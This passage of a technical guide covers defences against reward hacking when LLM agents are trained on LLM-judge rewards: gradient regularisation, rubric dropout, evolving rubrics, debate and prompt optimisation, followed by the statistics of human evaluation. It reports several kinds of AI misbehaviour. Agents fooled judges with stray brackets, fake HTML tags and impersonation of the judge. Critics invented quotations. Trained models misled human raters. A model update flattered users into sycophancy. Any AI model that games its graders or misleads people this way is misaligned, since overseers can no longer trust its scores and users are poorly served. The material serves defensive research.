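Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which lets the agent move far from its starting point but steers it away from places where the judge's reward changes sharply. A judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with an odd arrangement of brackets, then low marks if the arrangement changes slightly. A correct solution usually keeps its marks across many different wordings, so the method is less likely to steer the agent away from it.

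Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent writes outputs and the judge scores them. The software computes the gradient *g*, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the judge reward fastest, and how steep the rise would be.
2. The software moves the weights a tiny distance, ε × *g*, and computes the gradient there, *g*′. It reuses the same outputs and scores, so this needs no new judge calls.
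3. It goes back to the original weights and changes them in proportion to:

**update = *g* − (γ/2) × (*g*′ − *g*)/ε**

γ controls the strength of the correction. If the slope gets steeper ahead, *g*′ is larger than *g* and the update shrinks, while the update grows if the slope levels off.

The argument for the method is that true quality changes gradually, so if two nearly identical outputs get very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this premise is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

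The method was tested on GSM8K with a small judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The judge saw the question, the right answer and the agent's full response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5.

| Reward and safeguard | Accuracy, 0.5B agent | Accuracy, 1.5B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
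| Coded rule, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a safeguard, the larger agent ended up far worse than it started. Agents learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation did much better than the KL penalty for both agents, but not as well as the coded rule. The figures for the smaller agent are averages of three runs, while each figure for the larger one seems to come from a single run.

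In a related experiment, the change made each training step only about 1% longer. The weight update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while writing the outputs took 7.4 seconds. The size of the gradient also rose when hacking began, which gives the developer a warning sign without extra computation.

However, a judge's reward can also have broad peaks in the wrong places. Ackermann and colleagues say that gradient regularisation could then cause reward hacking, and that a small gradient would be misleading. They didn't see this happen, but their judge was given the right answer. A judge without a reference answer that mistakenly accepts the claim that food stops ibuprofen from raising blood pressure will probably accept it in almost any wording. A rubric that rewards long answers has the same problem, because an agent can lengthen an answer in many ways.

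The reference reset is easier to implement. It keeps the KL penalty but regularly makes the current agent the new reference, in place of the starting agent. In a summarisation experiment where a large reward model stood in for the true objective, resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, two rounds should give the same result as one round with half the penalty, but no weaker penalty did as well as the resets. Ackermann and colleagues think the long training between resets lets the agent settle on broader peaks in the reward. However, the method takes many more training steps.

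### Hiding part of the rubric

An agent gains most from a trick when the judge rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward less predictable by randomly leaving out some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, and the reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the output meets. The method scores all outputs for the same request on the same criteria because GRPO compares them. It draws a new selection at each step and always keeps at least three criteria.

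Dropout makes the reward noisier for an output that depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five. If the software drops each criterion with probability *f*, then:

**variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion**

With *f* at 0.5, both answers keep an average lead of 2.5 points. The variance of that lead is 6.25 for the first answer and 1.25 for the second, so the first has more than twice the standard deviation. Noise slows learning, so it should hold back tricks aimed at one criterion more than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

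They trained Qwen3 agents of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the agents' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest agent, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
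|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the agent's best score but reduced the decline after it. On science questions, the agent's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. A developer with a hidden check would gain more by stopping training at the peak, where the agent scored 67.5 even without dropout, so dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell where the peak is.

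The benefit also varied. Dropping half the criteria did not help the smallest agent on medical questions, and for the smaller agents, the better share to drop differed between tasks. In a test of several shares on medical questions, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria matched or beat ordinary training. Dropping 60% did slightly worse, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Each setting had only one run.

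Rubrics often repeat the same requirement, which weakens the method. If three criteria all require clear organisation, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped the criteria in each group together. This raised the stronger judge's scores further for both subjects and all three sizes.

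Dropout adds no judge calls, but it can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues found that missing criteria lower answer quality even with a strong judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead checks criteria with code wherever possible and shows the judge only the material it needs for each of the others, which gives the agent fewer ways to trick the judge.

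### Rewriting the rubric as the agent changes

Missing criteria may become obvious only once the agent starts to exploit their absence. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training. At each step:

1. The current agent writes eight answers to a request, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights.
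3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the agent's answers against the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the agent.

One of their examples is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that only checks whether the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acid gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers shows that the first addition is a fault and the second is a merit.

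Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training direction is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the proof applies only if every criterion already in the rubric is one the user cares about and has the right weight. If o3-mini adds a criterion the user doesn't care about, the limit is no longer guaranteed.

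They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent on rubrics written by people, with and without the additions. The additions improved results by up to 8 percentage points on tests that included AlpacaEval and a set of expert questions. However, the additions also required eight more comparisons per request at each step and nearly doubled the number of criteria to grade, since the general rubrics started with about ten.

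*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, goes further and trains the model that writes the rubrics. This model reads a set of the agent's current answers and writes yes-or-no criteria for them. A fixed judge then applies the criteria. Training alternates between the rubric writer and the agent.

The rubric writer earns a reward for criteria that separate the answers. If *v* is the share of answers that meet a criterion, the reward for that criterion is *v*(1 − *v*), which is highest when half the answers meet it and zero when all or none do. This helps because a good agent may meet every general criterion and then have nothing left to learn from. But a criterion about bullet points can divide the answers as evenly as one about accuracy, and reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged. The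 rubric writer is therefore also rewarded when its criteria correctly order a separate set of answers whose ranking is already known. It doesn't see these answers when it writes the criteria.

The known rankings seem essential. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the agent's answers differ. Late in training, it averaged 27.0 on medical questions, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. They suspect that the criteria that best separate the answers are often the ones the agent is learning to exploit.

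*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports that training with 8-billion-parameter models produced better agents than training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model or with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. An agent trained this way now answers all AI queries in WeChat's search service, tens of millions a day. People searched more, stayed longer and gave more positive responses than they did with the previous model. Longer visits are weak evidence of better answers, though, since people may also stay because they haven't found what they need.

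Other versions differ in when and how the rubric changes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the rubric writer and the agent in the same training step. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the agent's errors but preserves the original requirements, a sensible precaution when a language model is editing what a user asked for. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics for research agents and, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), adds negative rules against exploits as they appear.

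*RubricArmor*, which repairs rubrics before training, criticises all such methods for responding only to behaviour the agent has already shown. This is a reason to repair rubrics before training and also update them during it, since an attacker model can't foresee everything a trained agent will do. Changing the rubric also makes the judge reward harder to interpret, because a score of 0.8 at step 400 may reflect different criteria from 0.8 at step 100, so the hidden check has to stay the same throughout.

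### Training the agent against a critic

In debate training, a second player looks for faults in the agent's answer and tries to convince the judge that it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition mathematics. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself and didn't change during training. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Each round has four steps:

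1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and the solver's reward *r* is the share of verdicts in its favour.
4. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then updates the shared model from both roles.

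After training, only the solver's first answer matters to the user, and the critic is no longer needed.

One experiment compared debate with training a solver on the judge's verdicts alone. The solver trained without debate soon learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its outputs did so by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. In debate, where there was a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to impersonate anyone.

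On new problems, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.63% without a critic and 74.74% with one. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.30%. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of what the judge's errors had cost:

**share recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%**

This percentage is uncertain because it depends on the 77.30%, which comes from one run. If that figure were one point higher, the percentage would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, it would be 57%. The other two figures pool three runs without a critic and four with a critic.

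Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for chance, to track how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Some of this stability may come from slower training, because debate used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak.

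#### When the judge is weaker

To see whether debate helps a judge that can't solve the problems, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critique helped more, bringing accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, letting the solver answer had made no difference.

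Against the weakened judge, the critic's arguments included invented quotations from the solution and a false claim that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's reply contained capitals and accusations.

A critic can also make a judge's verdicts worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training on it, found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can compare the critic and the judge on a few hundred labelled outputs before starting a debate run.

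#### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also trains on the judge's verdicts, so it can learn to exploit the judge in the other direction. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew long, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up.

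The limit doesn't make the critic honest. In most runs, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques with demands, in bold and capitals, for a verdict against the solver. They accept some dishonesty because only the solver's answer reaches the user, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side. A short limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

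Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to persuade the judge with baseless objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The two results may be more similar than they seem, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic took over without a word limit.

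A solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and a hostile critic lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training still pushes the solver toward right solutions.

Some simpler changes failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up hacking, and making the solver write in numbered steps lowered its accuracy. Keeping the critic fixed while the solver trained was no better than having no critic. Training on only a fifth of the problems also sped up hacking, perhaps because a trick that fools the judge works on every problem, while mathematical skill takes more varied practice.

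All of these problems had definite answers. If a critic says that a reply about ibuprofen is misleading and the judge doesn't know the medicine, the judge can only go by which side sounds more convincing.

### Improving the prompt instead of the weights

Training hides what an agent has learned in billions of numbers. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and let another language model improve the agent's written instructions, which people can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, did this with a method called GEPA:

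1. The agent attempts a few tasks with its current instructions and receives its rewards.
2. A stronger model reads the instructions, outputs and rewards, and writes new instructions.
3. The agent tries the same tasks again. If its average reward has risen, the new instructions join a pool of candidates.
4. GEPA picks the next candidate to improve from those that did best on at least one validation task, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas.

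The agent was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Each of the three test settings had a known flaw in the reward. In one, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the agent earned a reward for following it. In another, the agent earned a reward for agreeing with users' delusions if the users trusted AI, but not if they were sceptical. In the third, it had to build a chain of words and criticise its own work, and the judge marked it down for the faults it admitted.

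When the optimised instructions led to frequent hacking, they usually described the trick openly, whereas agents trained with reinforcement learning often used the same tricks without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The developer can also delete the lines that describe the trick. When a language model deleted them, the judge reward fell, hacking became less common and the true reward rose. This was easier than checking instructions for an unknown trick, because the model had been told which one to look for.

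Readable instructions may also omit a trick that the agent already uses without being told. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the agent rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions said, so the optimiser did not need to write this behaviour into the instructions. A few prompts caused hacking without describing it. The experiments also covered only tricks simple enough to need no reasoning, and in most experiments the optimiser was told to look for exploits.

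Biddulph and Carroll found that reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the agent as prompt optimisation did. But in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Prompt optimisation may therefore be most useful for showing a developer which loopholes to close before a full training run. It can also help explain a trained agent's behaviour, if the optimiser is given that agent's outputs and rewards.

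Readable prompts help catch exploitation only if someone reads them. The prompt change mentioned earlier, which raised an explanation score to 80.0% without making the agent any more precise, came from an automatic optimiser for document review. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's favoured terms. Anyone reading the prompt could have seen this passage, but the judge's score showed only a large improvement.

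In another case, a software error reversed the label on a contract that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

The developers responded by adding coded checks that run before any model can approve a revision. These limit how much each revision may change, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. The system also reverses revisions that lower the pass rate. In about 50 rounds, these safeguards and others blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The test sets also include a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. None of this would reliably catch an agent that imitates the judge's vocabulary, because the same judge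 also scores the explanations on new cases. To catch that, someone still has to read the prompt or check the work against known answers.

### Choosing among the methods

These experiments used different tasks, judges and measures of the truth, so comparing their gains doesn't show which method is best. The methods' requirements are easier to compare.

| Method | Extra computing | What else it needs | Main weakness |
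|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | none in training | a hidden check at regular checkpoints | ends the learning |
| KL penalty | probabilities from the starting model | a choice of β | slows sound learning too |
| Gradient regularisation | about 1% per step in one experiment | access to the weights and a choice of γ | broad peaks that are wrong |
| Rubric Dropout | none | a rubric with enough criteria | can't add missing criteria |
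| Evolving rubrics | another model reads outputs throughout training | a capable rubric writer, and ideally answers with a known ranking | criteria the user never wanted |
| Debate | a critique for each solution, and more training steps | a critic that recognises errors better than the judge | the critic exploits the judge |
| Prompt optimisation | far fewer agent calls than training | a strong optimiser and a careful reader | often earns less reward than training |

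A hidden check is useful for all of these methods, because each has a setting to choose, such as the strength of the penalty, the share of criteria to drop or the length of a critique. We can't use the judge reward to choose these settings, since one that allows more hacking may well raise that reward. After repeated tuning against the hidden check, the final assessment needs fresh tasks.

The developer of the health website could start by optimising the agent's prompt against the rubric and having a pharmacist read the result. If the optimised prompt instructs the agent to add a disclaimer to every reply, the rubric needs revising before training begins. Training could then use Rubric Dropout and a mild KL penalty, which add little overhead. Debate would be worth trying only if the critic could spot false medical claims that the judge misses, which the developer could check using the pharmacist's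 labels.

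## Deciding whether the trained agent serves the user

By the end of training, a developer has used the hidden check to choose a checkpoint, and perhaps also a judge prompt or penalty strength, so the final assessment needs fresh tasks. It also needs people who know what the user wanted, because an answer key or a panel of models only approximates that.

### Setting up the comparison

The most useful comparison is with the agent as it was before training. The health website's developer could collect a few hundred recent questions from readers and have the trained and untrained agents answer each one. The untrained agent should get the best instructions and sampling settings the developer can find, because some gains from training disappear when the untrained agent gives its most likely answer.

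Raters see the two replies in random order and aren't told which agent wrote which. But if training has doubled the length of the replies or filled them with headings, anyone who watched the training run will recognise the trained agent's replies, so the developer's own team shouldn't do the rating.

The raters should be people who hold the objective. Readers can judge whether a reply is clear and short enough, but most can't tell whether it is true. The pharmacist can check the facts but may not notice that a reply is hard to follow. The pilot study by Kwon and colleagues used raters who held the objective, but it had no untrained agent for comparison.

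Raters should say which reply they prefer, and why, before they see any rubric. Raters who see the rubric first will probably look for the qualities it names, and the medical agent that Mahmoud and colleagues trained looked better when judged with its rubric and worse when judged without it. Afterwards, raters can score qualities the rubric leaves out, such as tone or whether the reply answers the question. A language model's benchmark score can't replace these ratings, because an agent can score well by misleading the judge.

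### How many outputs people have to rate

With 200 outputs and a success rate near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise from 60% to 65%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level. If each agent answers its own set of tasks, the number of outputs needed per agent is:

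**7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470**

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the rise. The developer therefore needs about 1,500 outputs from each agent. At three minutes per rating, 3,000 ratings take 150 hours. Detecting a rise of 10 points would take only about 350 outputs from each agent.

Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number of ratings needed, because tasks on which both succeed or both fail add no noise to the difference in success rates. If the trained agent newly succeeds on 10% of tasks and newly fails on 5%, the developer needs about 460 tasks, or 920 ratings, to detect the difference. The reduction is smaller if the two agents succeed on very different tasks. If raters instead choose between two replies, detecting a 55% preference for the trained agent takes about 780 comparisons.

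Wang's experiments show that a smaller test can be misleading. On 200 problems, one run with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge appeared to gain as much as 8.5 points, but the average over the four runs with that judge and agent never rose by more than 3 points. Even on 500 new problems, the 5.4-point gain from training on the answer key had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6 points.

### Correcting the judge with old error rates

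Human ratings are expensive, and the judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply. A developer who has already measured the judge's error rates may therefore want to correct its pass rate, the share of outputs it accepts. Rearranging the earlier formula for acceptance gives:

**estimated accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for both kinds of judge error, accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones, and finds that under some conditions the corrected estimate is more precise than human evaluation alone. But the error rates used in the correction must hold for the outputs the judge is now scoring, and training changes those outputs.

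Before training, Zhou's judge had a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a true-positive rate of 0.964. After training, the error rates in one run imply that it accepted about 92% of the agent's answers. A developer who used the old error rates would calculate:

**(0.918 − 0.651) ÷ (0.964 − 0.651) ≈ 0.85**

The true accuracy was 0.20. The false-positive rate had risen to 0.906, so the extra acceptances were wrong answers, but the formula counts them as correct. An agent that had not improved would appear to have gained more than 60 points.

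Switching to a judge that took no part in training helps only somewhat. Zhou had other models score the same answers, and their error rates before and after training give these results:

| Judge | Pass rate after training | Accuracy estimated from old error rates | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 92% | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 61% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 39% | 20% |

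Measuring the error rates again removes the bias. The false-positive rate is now 0.906 and the difference between the two rates is only 0.059, so the estimate is (0.918 − 0.906) ÷ 0.059, or about 0.20. However, dividing by 0.059 multiplies errors by about 17, so a measured pass rate that is one point too high makes the estimated accuracy 17 points too high.

The developer must also label the trained agent's outputs to get fresh error rates. With 200 labels, about 160 for wrong answers and 40 for right ones, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of roughly 35 points, even if the judge's pass rate came from all 1,319 test questions. Counting the right answers among those 200 outputs gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so using the judge makes the estimate far less precise here.

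*Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample, but accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates in a statistical test that limits the chance of a false positive. The test protects a developer from overconfidence, provided the labelled sample comes from the trained agent.

### Combining human labels with judge scores

Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to use the judge. It takes the judge's average score on many outputs and adds a correction measured on a few that people have labelled:

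**estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's score) on the labelled outputs**

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 5,000 replies from the trained agent. On another 200 replies, chosen at random, the pharmacist accepts 75% and the judge accepts 89%. The pharmacist's estimated acceptance rate for the agent's replies is 0.90 + (0.75 − 0.89), or 76%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the new labels measure the judge's bias on the outputs in question. But a bad judge can make it noisier than an estimate from the labels alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections of this kind and presents software for small evaluations.

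Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the true ones. However many outputs the judge scores, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most:

**1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)**

They prove that no other unbiased method can beat this limit when the labelled outputs are a simple random sample. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's success rate. In that case, an estimate from 200 labels and the judge's verdicts can be no more precise than one from 400 labels alone.

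In tests on exam questions and chat replies, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but the factor stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it assessed.

The correlation between Zhou's judge and the truth fell from about 0.28 before training to 0.09 after it. With unlimited scores from this judge, 200 labels would be worth about 217 before training and 202 after. The version that solved each problem first would do far better, multiplying the value of the labels by more than ten for an agent that is right 20% of the time. The limit of two doesn't apply to this version because it is right much more often than the agent. Dorner and colleagues list tasks that are much easier to check than to do as one of the exceptions to that limit.

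High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge's scores save any work. Suppose 90% of the agent's replies are good and the judge accepts a random 90%. Its verdicts would match the replies' actual quality 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but the correlation would be zero, so its scores would be useless.

Without human labels, a judge can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and it marks an agent right whenever their answers match. Both agents answer that 80% correctly. The untrained agent gets half of the remaining questions right, for a true accuracy of 90%, and the trained agent gets three quarters right, for 95%. On the questions where the judge is wrong, it matches an agent only when the agent is wrong too. It therefore gives the untrained agent 90% and the trained one 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this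 reversal always happens when both agents correctly answer every question the judge does and one agent is more accurate than the other. Training that makes an agent better than its judge could therefore look harmful.

### Whether people can be misled too

Human labels are useful only if the people who give them can recognise good work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this harder, though their rewards didn't come from a prompted judge. For questions about long passages, they used reward models trained on human judgements of either answers to such questions or general chat. For programming problems, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

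The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they assessed answers to 250 questions without knowing whether each came from the agent before or after training. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

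| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The agents' true accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators remained careful, using the full three minutes on reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained agent's programs than on the untrained one's (558 seconds against 540). With the reward model made for the reading task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

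The agents that Wen and colleagues trained invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the agents became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute what this shows about ordinary training. They found major bugs in the training code, which they argue made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. According to *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, a longer account of the same criticism, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. On those examples, the agent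 could learn little except how to persuade. The critics fixed the bugs and reran only one setting, using a newer model and the general reward model, and there training appeared to greatly improve true performance.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. It is much weaker evidence that people are a safe check, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers from agents that had become no more accurate. Training an agent on tasks beyond its ability may create similar conditions without any bug.

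*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) collected invented claims from a model at three points in training and asked each version of the model whether they were true. Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise, but later versions were worse at recognising invented claims. The trained agent is therefore a poor choice for helping people check its work.

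The developer can measure how well the raters spot false replies by mixing in some that the pharmacist has already found to be false. These should come from the trained agent, because the untrained agent's obvious mistakes would make the raters look better than they are. If the raters approve half of the false replies, their approval is evidence about clarity but not accuracy.

#### When users like the wrong thing

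People can also approve of an agent that serves them badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited this behaviour.

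The update did well on most tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no test for sycophancy in its release process, launched the update. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after completing the rollout.

This reward came from people, but the assessment would have failed in the same way if it had come from a prompted judge. The tests didn't cover the quality that got worse, and the users' approval partly reflected the fault. The health website's readers might likewise prefer a reply that tells them not to worry. The developer should take a pharmacist's vague unease seriously even if the average rating is good. The developer could also extend the test set to cover replies to worried readers and check whether the agent reassures them without grounds.

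### Habits that spread beyond the training tasks

A fault that an agent learns on one kind of task may also appear on other kinds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The company later found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

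OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some outputs that mentioned the creatures then ended up in the training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4 because its training began before anyone found the cause.

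OpenAI doesn't say whether a prompted judge produced the reward. Either way, testing only on requests for the Nerdy personality would have missed the spread. The health website's developer should therefore also test the agent on requests unlike those in training, especially if it will do other jobs.

Researchers disagree about how readily reward hacking leads to more serious misconduct. In the best-known result, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack the rewards in the company's own programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up study from the UK AI Security Institute by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes this finding. Rewards for programming usually come from running tests, so the Anthropic result is only indirect evidence about prompted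 judges.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports the opposite outcome. Its model learned to hack and sometimes found new hacks in new settings, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. One difference is that MacDiarmid and colleagues had also trained their models on synthetic documents, while this experiment used reinforcement learning alone. That difference may explain the contrasting results, but comparing two separate experiments can't establish that it does.

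A standard safety audit may not show whether a particular agent serves the user. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a large model that was trained on 80 tasks known to be open to reward hacking. The model misbehaved far outside those tasks, but in the company's automated audit and many of its standard tests, it looked as well behaved overall as it had before training.

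A more direct test, which OpenAI describes on its alignment blog, is to make the agent choose between its grader and its user. Researchers first train a model on documents that give it a belief about what the grader rewards, such as a particular way of writing code. If the model then writes code that way, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want the same thing. The researchers therefore also give it a conflicting belief about what the user or developer wants and observe which belief it acts on.

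A simpler version of the test needs no extra training. If the rubric rewarded disclaimers, the health website's developer could ask both the trained and untrained agents for a one-sentence answer with no disclaimer, on questions where leaving it out is safe. If only the trained agent adds the disclaimer anyway, it is still doing what the judge rewarded at the user's expense. The developer could repeat the test for each of the other habits that the judge rewarded.
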